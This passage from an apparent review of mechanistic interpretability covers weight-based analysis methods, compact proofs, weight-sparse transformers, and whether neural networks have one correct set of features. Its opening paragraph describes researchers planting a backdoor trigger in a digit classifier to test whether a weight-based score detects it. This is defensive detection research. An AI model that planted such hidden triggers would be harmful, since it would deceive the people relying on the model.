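To test the weight-based score, they inserted a backdoor into a classifier that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. They stamped a small black diamond on some of the training images and labelled all of these as 9. Comparing the model's outputs on clean images before and after this training missed the backdoor, because no clean image contains the diamond. The score detected the change and traced it to the output for 9. Leaving out the dataset is a clear advantage in cases like this, since someone looking for a backdoor doesn't have the images that trigger it.

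The score can be computed without data, but it still assumes an input distribution, because it equals the cosine similarity of the two models' outputs averaged over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. For example, a model that computes x₁·x₂ and one that computes x₁ behave identically if x₂ is always 1. Over normally distributed inputs, however, the average product of their outputs is the average of x₁²·x₂, which is 0, so their similarity is also 0.

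A score of exactly 1 means that the two models compute the same function on every possible input, up to a positive scale factor. But any score between 0 and 1 depends on the choice of the normal distribution, which is probably very different from the distribution of activations in a real model.

### Reading codes from the weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies ordinary ReLU networks that evaluate logical formulas. Its theory, feature channel coding, builds on the AND neuron from the start of this section. A network can compute "x₃ and x₆" on several such neurons, for instance neurons 4 and 10. This set of neurons is the feature's code. The code is visible in the first weight matrix, where x₃ and x₆ both have positive weights to the same neurons. One neuron can belong to many codes, as long as no two codes share too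 many neurons.

Researchers trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on a formula made of eight pairs of inputs, which is true if both inputs in at least one pair are 1. At first, the weight matrix showed no obvious pattern. They then placed the columns for each pair side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. The two columns in each pair were almost identical.

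The code for the pair x₃ and x₁₁ consists of six neurons (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15). x₃ and x₄, which are not a pair, share only neurons 0 and 4, so switching them on together produces a much weaker signal. Neurons with a negative weight to the output help suppress such false signals. They tend to have opposite weights for the two inputs of a pair, so they respond when only one is present.

Sorting the columns into pairs requires knowing the formula. To recover the formula from the weights alone, Adler and colleagues took the absolute value of every first-layer weight and matched each column with the column it correlated with most. Absolute values help because the weights for a pair have the same sign in some neurons and opposite signs in others. This method almost always recovered the whole formula when the network had enough training data to learn it well.

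The method uses no inputs, but it assumes that the formula consists of pairs. A researcher studying a language model would not know the form of the computation in advance.

In a second task, the network had to detect four consecutive 1s in a string of 128 bits. Adler and colleagues read off a code for each starting position from the signs of the weights, with about 13 neurons per code. To test the codes, they used them to interpret the network's hidden activations on new strings. This identified every position where four consecutive 1s began, with no false positives, in 82.6% of the strings. They had trained the network only to answer yes or no, but the codes show that it also represents where the four 1s are.

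*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found similar codes in another toy network. In its tests, moving the activation values produced by one feature onto the neurons of another always made the network output the second feature. So which neurons are active identifies the feature, regardless of the exact strength of each activation.

The training distribution also affects the codes. When Adler and colleagues made the formula true on 90% of training examples instead of 50%, very few neurons had negative weights to the output. This suggests that weights contain some information about how often different inputs occurred in training. But they already knew the frequencies, and nobody has shown how to infer such frequencies from the weights of a language model.

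A more immediate limitation is that these networks have only one hidden layer and inputs with known meanings. A second hidden layer would read encoded features, which someone would have to decode first. Adler and colleagues propose decoding layer by layer but don't have a general method. They suggest that an SAE could do it, which would make the result depend on a dataset again.

### Proofs about every input

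Instead of sampling inputs, one can try to prove something about all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each theorem guarantees a minimum accuracy b:

average over D of f(correct answer, model's answer) ≥ b

Here D is the input distribution, and f is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong.

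There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so the researchers could run the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, but it quickly becomes impossible with longer inputs. It also provides little insight, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out about a similar task.

Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the model works. In these transformers, the single attention head attends more to larger numbers, whatever their order, and copies the number it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. A proof based on this mechanism can handle many inputs at once. For everything that the mechanism doesn't explain, the proof assumes the worst possible effect. The table shows averages over 151 trained models:

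| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Checking each path through the model separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also using the mechanism within the paths | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantee becomes weaker because small unexplained effects add up in the worst case. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 logits and ten unexplained parts each raise or lower that lead by 0.3. If the directions are random, the model loses its lead only about 1% of the time. But in the worst case all ten parts lower the lead, by a total of 3 logits, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to compact proofs.

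Such proofs need an input distribution but no dataset. Gross and colleagues assume that every sequence of four numbers is equally likely. In a typical model from their experiments, the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This hardly affects the accuracy, because all four numbers are below 7 in only about one in 7,000 sequences. If the model mostly received small numbers, the same weights could have a much lower accuracy. The method works with other distributions, but someone has to specify them, and nobody knows how to write down the distribution of text that a language model will receive.

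A proof can avoid frequencies if its claim holds without exception. An example is "The neuron outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1", where each input is 0 or 1. This claim meets the strictest standard, but it describes the neuron's function, not its role. Few interesting claims of this kind are likely to be true of a large language model.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge explanations because, for a given data distribution, a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one a shorter proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that covers several layers. The proof has to account for errors from earlier layers, which each layer can enlarge. If every layer could double an error, an error of 0.001 would grow to about 1 after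 ten layers. Researchers also have to train the crosscoder on activations, so even such a proof would start from data.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, since most of its connections don't exist.

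To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels) that could still do the task with all other nodes held at their average activation. Averaged over 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's, which determines the closing mark.

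Some circuits are probably easier than others to find without examples of the task. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a person could trace it from the weights. They think this would probably be difficult for another circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested to decide between one closing bracket and two. Its simplified version has only 4 edges, but the channels involved have 283, and related components add another 1,217.

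Researchers used their understanding of the bracket circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. The circuit measures depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore make a flat list look nested, and a very long list should make the average too low. Both predictions were correct for the full model. Knowing a function has the advantage that it applies to inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

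The main disadvantage of weight-sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and use than similarly capable dense models, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier. Making a model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both its capabilities and its interpretability, but they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also linked a sparse model to an existing dense one so that changing a node in the sparse model produces a matching change in the dense one, which worked at least partly in two examples.

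### Small circuits that mislead

In a post with the same title as the paper, leogao (2025) calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". The circuits still depend on the set of prompts that defines the task, though not on any single prompt. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows how much this dependence can matter.

Drori trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search also found circuits for a nonsense task, where the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a task the model had no reason to learn.

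Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One node identified questions in the circuit, but its activation in the full model didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. In another circuit, a head attended evenly to all tokens, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him" because the first name is male. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these sentences, a circuit gives the same answer whether it uses the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. Likewise, the AND neuron can't be distinguished from a copy of x₁ if x₂ is always 1.

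The full model was also right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori repeated the search 100 times, and 77 of the resulting circuits were accurate enough on the original sentences. Many of these gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The circuits were simple and accurate on the chosen inputs, but they didn't describe the computation the model was doing.

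Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Drori's search set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post recommends removing random or deliberately harmful combinations of nodes, as parameter decomposition does. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit's nodes severely harms the model's performance, but they also said their test of faithfulness was imperfect.

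*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* explains single weights over the whole training distribution, so it doesn't need to choose a task. A language model writes a short description of when a weight matters, and the researchers check that description on new data. They could interpret 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. These explanations cover much more than one task, but they depend on the training distribution by design.

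### How independent each method is

None of these methods needs a specific prompt to state its result. They differ in whether they need a dataset and what they assume about the input distribution:

| Method | What researchers need first | Independence from inputs | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors of a bilinear image classifier | An output direction for each class | No assumption about the distribution, if they keep every eigenvalue | Accuracy on images |
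| Eigenvectors in a bilinear language model | An SAE trained on text | No specific prompt | Correlation with activations on text |
| Similarity score for bilinear models | A modified architecture | No dataset, but assumes a normal distribution | Known changes, such as a backdoor |
| Feature channel coding | The general form of the computation | No dataset | Known formulas and new strings |
| Compact proofs | A mechanism and a stated distribution | No dataset | The proof is the test |
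| Weight-sparse circuits | Examples of a task | No specific prompt | Ablation on the task |

Only the full set of eigenvectors meets the strictest standard, which it does by describing a function. Compact proofs are the only method here that can be tested without sampled inputs, because a valid proof is enough.

For the others, researchers still use inputs to check the result. Liu and Deng ablated features on prompts that strongly activated them, and Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness over text. In parameter decomposition, researchers use data even earlier, when they choose the components.

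Testing a claim on inputs doesn't make the claim depend on them. We can check that a neuron computes AND by trying all four combinations of its two binary inputs, whether or not they occur in real text. Random vectors, single tokens, and inputs designed to make the claim fail would also be acceptable tests of a function.

A claim about a feature's role has to be tested on the inputs the model actually receives. An ablation on the prompt that activates a feature most strongly shows that the feature can affect attention, but not how often it does. Similarly, tests on invented inputs can't show whether the AND neuron is useful, redundant or never active in a particular model. A definition based only on function can leave out the input distribution, but all three cases would then count as the same feature.

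## Whether there is one correct set of features

Two researchers could study the same weights on the same inputs, divide the computation into different features, and both predict the network's outputs. Realists about features think that at most one of these divisions is correct. They think a trained network implements a particular algorithm and its features are the variables of that algorithm, as in Olah's comparison of a network to a compiled program. Pluralists think the right features depend on the purpose of the description, so both researchers could be right.

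The strongest form of realism is the view that everything a network does is an operation on basic features stored in superposition. Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that these features need not match any concept a person would recognise. Even if realism is true, then, there may be features that researchers can't interpret.

### Three senses of "feature"

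Some of the disagreement is about the word, which researchers use in at least three senses:

- When someone asks for a definition, they tend to say that features are the basic variables of the algorithm that the network implements.
- In practice, they mostly mean a property of the input that the network represents and that they can use to steer its behaviour. SAE features for particular languages are an example.
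- In theoretical work, they often simply assume a set of features. "Toy Models of Superposition" gives its networks the features as inputs, so nobody has to ask what makes them features.

There has to be one correct set of features only if "feature" means a basic variable of the model's computation. An SAE feature can represent French and make a model write French whether or not the model computes with it as a unit.

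### Two, four or twenty features

Suppose a vision model has to classify twenty images, each showing a red egg, a blue egg, a red cube or a blue cube. One layer represents how red and how cube-shaped the object is, and the next layer uses these two properties to choose among the four kinds.

The obvious description has two features, redness and cubeness, because the next layer uses those variables. But four features, one for each kind of object, would predict the answers just as well, and so would twenty, one for each image. An SAE might learn two features, then four, then twenty as its dictionary grows, because the larger sets need fewer active features at a time or leave less error.

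The larger sets are useful for testing. Software testers often divide a program's possible inputs into groups that it should treat alike, then test each group. Similarly, if the model behaves the same way on all blue cubes, a researcher can test it with four images instead of twenty. One feature per item can also be the right level of detail for facts that a model has memorised. No general rule gives a celebrity's date of birth, so an account of how a model stores birthdays needs an entry for each person.

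The three descriptions differ on new inputs, though. A researcher with the two-feature description can predict the model's answer for a red pyramid by measuring its redness and cubeness. The other descriptions don't cover pyramids. So pluralism is more convincing when researchers know in advance which inputs matter than when they want to predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

A network could also use two overlapping sets of features at once. For example, a model might represent a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit looks up facts about elephants, so it reads the elephant combination as a unit. Another reads furriness to predict whether an animal will trigger allergies. Describing the first circuit by attributes or the second by animals would add many connections, so a realist would probably have to accept both sets.

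### Three explanations of modular addition

The true variables can be hard to find even in a tiny network. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer trained on such sums represents each number with sines and cosines, which give its position on a circle. They checked the MLP on every possible input and concluded that it multiplies these values, but they didn't explain how ReLU neurons could multiply.

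A later hypothesis was that the neurons approximate two squares whose difference gives the product, as in a bilinear MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* then gave a third account, in which the MLP approximates an integral.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let w be the angle of one step around the circle, which is 30 degrees on a clock. For inputs a and b, a neuron with phase φ reads

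cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

It applies a ReLU and adds the result, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), to the logit of each possible answer c. If the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, each neuron acts as one sample point, and their sum approximates an integral over all phases:

∫ ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The last factor is largest when c is the correct answer. For 9 + 5, it is 1 when c is 2 and about 0.87 when c is 1 or 3. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is 0.5 for 9 and 5, but it is 0 for any two numbers on opposite sides of the clock. A network would therefore have to repeat the calculation with other values of w.

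The three accounts describe largely the same MLP outputs but differ about the neurons. "It multiplies" leaves the neurons unexplained. The squares hypothesis requires groups of neurons that together trace a parabola, and the integral account requires phases spread around the circle, which anyone can look for in the weights. This supports a modest form of realism, because looking inside the MLP can show that one account is better than another. The example also shows that researchers can hold a plausible account for some time before replacing it with a better one.

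Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. *Modular addition without black-boxes* reports that Zhong and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms, the "clock" and the "pizza", in networks that differed in how much they relied on attention. So even if each network has one correct set of features, the task doesn't determine it.

Pluralists can argue that researchers have identified true variables with confidence only in toy networks like these. But *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports circular features for days of the week and months of the year in real language models. It uses interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to argue that these circles are the fundamental units in tasks such as counting forward from a given day.

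### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that SAEs with large enough dictionaries would find the true features of a language model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had been missing information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had some of the same information. Testing every combination was impractical, so the paper used an approximate rule that counted a feature as new if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity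 below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE.

By this measure, 657 features in a dictionary of 1,536 had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them fires on "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. This result alone shouldn't worry a realist, who can reply that the dictionary needs to be larger.

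The test of atomicity is more of a problem, because it suggests that larger dictionaries contain combinations of simpler features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE rebuilt each vector from an average of about four of its 2,304 units. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's units, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

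But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and researchers had to choose its dictionary size too. It also shows that a vector has parts, but not that the model uses them separately. A circuit that recalls facts about Einstein might use the whole vector at once. Still, the experiments cast serious doubt on the idea that making an SAE larger will eventually produce the canonical set. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such a set exists, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

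Even a perfect dictionary could contain more directions than the model has concepts. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a model that stores information about the current word as x and copies information about the previous word to the same position as A·y, where A is a fixed matrix, so the stream contains x + A·y. "Toxic" has one direction when it describes the current word and another when it describes the previous one, so 1,000 concepts produce 2,000 directions. If the model combined concepts by multiplying them in pairs, there could be a million directions.

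Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a conjecture about real networks. Under a computational definition, two "toxic" directions should probably count as two features if later layers treat them differently, though someone listing the model's concepts would count one.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

A correct set of features should also not depend on an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

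Paulo and Belrose then used an algorithm to pair each feature with one in the other dictionary to maximize the average similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors, and called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, training from two different seeds produced only 30% shared features.

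The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had good descriptions. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for predicting where the feature is active. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10, so a researcher who trained only that SAE would have missed this feature.

Agreement between runs fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with the ‖z‖₁ penalty than for those that keep only the k largest entries. These differences may help explain why earlier work on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries, found over 90% of features in both runs, and why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training as robust to the seed. Seed dependence is therefore evidence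 about SAEs at least as much as about the models they describe.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer the pessimistic reading. They estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

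They also built a synthetic example in which different SAEs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features. For example, the circle of weekdays lies in a plane, and any two perpendicular directions in that plane describe it equally well, so two SAEs could learn different directions but recover the same plane.

A realist can reply that the correct units are sometimes subspaces and not single directions. This seems plausible, but Liu and Deng define a feature by one encoder vector and one decoder vector, and neither vector would have any special meaning in such a subspace.

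### Many explanations of one small network

These problems might not disappear even if researchers could check every possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this for a tiny MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates were consistent with one another and with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

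They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that matched their variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

An invented network with one hidden layer shows where some of these interpretations come from:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

C = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

output = ½ + ½A − (3/2)B − ½C

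The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neuron B computes AND, and C is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it computes OR if we treat both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we treat only 2 as "true". Either label is consistent with the rest of the network, because B and C are enough to determine the output.

A realist has a good reply, which is that A counts the inputs that are 1 and computes neither OR nor AND. The ambiguity arises only when we force its three values into two categories. Some of the 45,500 interpretations probably arise in the same way. But this reply doesn't explain why there were 85 circuits, or why both algorithms fitted.

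When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further.

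These are toy networks, and a language model trained on many tasks may allow fewer alternatives. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who claims the problem disappears in larger models would have to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction is based on matching an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. An explanation has to predict what happens when researchers intervene on the model, not just what the model normally outputs.

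For example, given the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should output "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. The test uses an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the model's activations in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. Researchers take the values of those coordinates from a prompt where the first name is repeated, insert them into the Juana prompt, and convert the result back into activations. If the algorithm correctly describes the model, the model should then output "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

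The result depends on which maps researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it. The proof assumes that there are countably many inputs, that every layer preserves all the information in the input, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order. Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table that sends each swapped combination to activations that happen to produce the required answer.

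Their experiments went beyond the theorem by also fitting algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm for repeated names reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random, untrained weights. The same score from such a map on a trained model would therefore not be evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

Linear maps didn't have this problem. They came close to a perfect score only once the largest model, with 410 million parameters, was fully trained. But using them assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that models store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because a linear map may miss real variables and an unrestricted one can find variables that aren't there.

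The theorem proves that a suitable map exists. As the paper acknowledges, it does not prove that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. Testing maps on very different prompts might therefore rule out many false matches.

*Parasite Features* (2026) describes cases where even linear maps mislead, by linking causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

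A perfect match also does not show where the model holds each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a model and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention even if the model has no separate part for each of the algorithm's variables. Identifying separate parts also requires dividing the model's variables into blocks and assigning each block to one of the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that several such assignments can exist for the same network and algorithm. Defining a feature as "the part of the model that holds this variable" would then require choosing among them.

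### Narrowing the choice

Realists can accept that many descriptions fit a network's behaviour and still argue that most of them are bad. They can prefer the simplest description, require it to match the weights, and check whether it recurs across training runs.

Simplicity helps choose between sets of features only once someone has decided how to measure it. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six features, with two active for each object, or nine features, one for each combination. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours the nine, because only one is active for each object. But describing an object takes the same number of bits with either dictionary, since naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes 2·log₂ 3 ≈ 3.17 bits, and naming one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The six-feature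 dictionary is also shorter.

The simplest set of features also depends on the inputs, as it did in parameter decomposition when two features always appeared together. Requiring parameter components to be simple involves the same choice of how to measure simplicity. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the possible explanations to one.

Still, simplicity is more than a matter of taste, because the complexity of the map needed to match a network to an algorithm reflects something the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues needed a nonlinear map with eight layers to match the algorithm for repeated names almost perfectly throughout training, but by the end of training, maps with one or two layers were enough. Nobody has a principled cut-off, however, for how complex a map may be.

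Matching the weights is a stronger constraint. In the cubes and eggs example, the next layer's weights would show that it reads redness and cubeness, which rules out four or twenty features as its variables. A lookup-table map would fail if researchers also had to show which weights carry out each step of the algorithm. Requiring researchers to justify what an explanation leaves out, as Méloux and colleagues suggest, could also eliminate many of the 85 XOR circuits, because those circuits only had to work when the rest of the network was removed.

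The weights don't always favour a single set of features. If some circuits read the animal features and others read the attribute features, the weights would support both sets. When a layer rotates a plane, its weights determine the rotation but not which directions in the plane to call features.

Agreement across training runs is useful evidence, as it was for separating real weights from interference in toy models. *in search of natural features* reports that repeated searches of a small model's residual stream found roughly the same few points, even under different conventions, though the exact points depended on the search procedure and to some extent on the data.

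Agreement between SAEs can also come from the training method. SAEs with the same sparsity penalty might all learn nine combinations of colour and shape from a model that reads the two separately. One study found matching features in SAEs from adjacent layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in that collection had started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to the match.

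Joshi and colleagues suggest using evidence to identify a class of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish, a more modest aim than finding the one true explanation. A new kind of test can then divide that class. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet.

The test needed to choose between two sets of features may be a kind of text that nobody has tried. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns features from pairs of texts in which some concepts have changed. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them. A realist can claim that the model has separate features for the two, or that it has only one, but the data can't show which claim is right until someone finds texts in which sentiment changes and topic doesn't.

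## What a score has to be compared with

Researchers who agree on a definition and a set of features can still disagree about how many computational features a layer has. The definition gives each feature a score, but they have to compare that score with something else before they can count the computational features or report a finding.

### Where to put the cut-off

Liu and Deng plotted their three measures of token coherence for all the features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and each measure varied continuously, with no gap separating the scores into two groups. The effectiveness of virtual weights has no such gap either. Without a gap to put the cut-off in, the number of features that pass depends on where someone sets it.

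Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each measure at its median in one layer. Half of that layer's features therefore pass each measure, and at most 50% can pass all three, however coherent the features are. If the measures were independent, 0.5³ = 12.5% would pass all three. But the measures are correlated, with average rank correlations of 0.53–0.69 in Gemma-2-9B. If three normally distributed scores all had rank correlations of 0.6 with each other, about 28% of features would be on the better side of all three medians.

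We should therefore expect about a quarter of the features in that layer to pass, whatever they are like, so the averages of about a quarter that Liu and Deng report for the Gemma models are weak evidence about how many features have a clear token meaning. Comparisons between layers are more informative because the same cut-offs apply to every layer of a model.

Liu and Deng's sensitivity tests support this. They moved all three cut-offs together, from the 25th percentile of the chosen layer to the 75th. For write scores in Gemma-2-9B, the average share that passed fell from 50.5% to 10.0%. But the pattern across layers hardly changed, and its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.95 in all three models. Read scores were less stable. In Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from 48.8% to 2.7%, and the correlation dropped as low as 0.72. The tests always used the same layer to set the cut-offs,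 so they don't show how much the choice of layer matters.

Comparisons between models are harder, because each model has its own cut-offs. For write scores, the top tokens must have an average cosine similarity of 0.33 in Gemma-2-9B but only 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a feature with a similarity of 0.2 would pass only in Llama. A single cut-off wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since token vectors may be spread differently in the two models.

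### More heads give more chances

Liu and Deng count a feature as a query specialist if it passes the cut-off in any head of the next layer. Suppose that a feature with no real role has a 1% chance of passing in each head. If the heads are independent, its chance of passing somewhere is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15% with 16 heads

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28% with 32 heads

Gemma-2-9B has 16 heads per layer and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Heads with similar functions would lower these figures, but adding heads can only increase the total.

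Correcting for the number of heads can reverse a comparison. More features qualify in Gemma-2-9B (54%) than in Gemma-2-2B (40%), which has 8 heads per layer. If the heads were independent, these totals would mean roughly 4.7% of features per head in the larger model and 6.1% in the smaller one. The figure for Llama would be about 0.3%, so the correction makes Llama look even less like Gemma. Liu and Deng also plot the average number of specialists per head, which is a better basis for comparing models.

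The 1% rate of chance passes is invented, and the real rate could be much higher. How strict a 95% cut-off is depends on how widely the scores are spread. If a feature's scores with 16,384 keys are random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the ten highest keys receive about 1% of the simulated attention. If the standard deviation is 12, they receive over 99%, and nearly every feature qualifies as a query specialist by chance.

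To estimate the share of features that pass by chance, one could apply the same random rotation to all the normalised decoder vectors before multiplying them by the head's matrices, then measure the share that still pass. The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but destroys any special alignment with the head.

### Scores in arbitrary units

A raw score can change even if the features do exactly the same thing. Take a feature with encoder vector e, bias b and decoder vector d in an SAE that uses a ReLU. For any positive number c, we can multiply e and b by c and divide d by c:

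ReLU(x·(c·e) + c·b) · (d/c) = ReLU(x·e + b) · d

The feature still fires on the same inputs and contributes the same vector to the reconstruction, but its read scores are multiplied by c and its write scores are divided by c.

The feature in the three-token model has the encoder vector (0.9, 0.1), the bias −0.5 and the decoder vector (0.2, 1.0). With c = 10, these become (9, 1), −5 and (0.02, 0.1). On "apologize", the feature's activation rises from 0.4 to 4, but its contribution is still (0.08, 0.4). The read score for "apologize" rises from 0.9 to 9, and the write score for "for" falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The virtual weight to a later feature falls from 0.6 to 0.06.

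Rescaling can also change whether a feature passes a test. A softmax over the feature's three read scores originally has an entropy of about 0.93, close to the maximum of 1.10. After rescaling, the entropy is about 0.003, so the feature seems to respond to a single token. Liu and Deng normalise the decoder vectors, which prevents this problem for their write scores and attention scores, but not for the entropy of their read scores.

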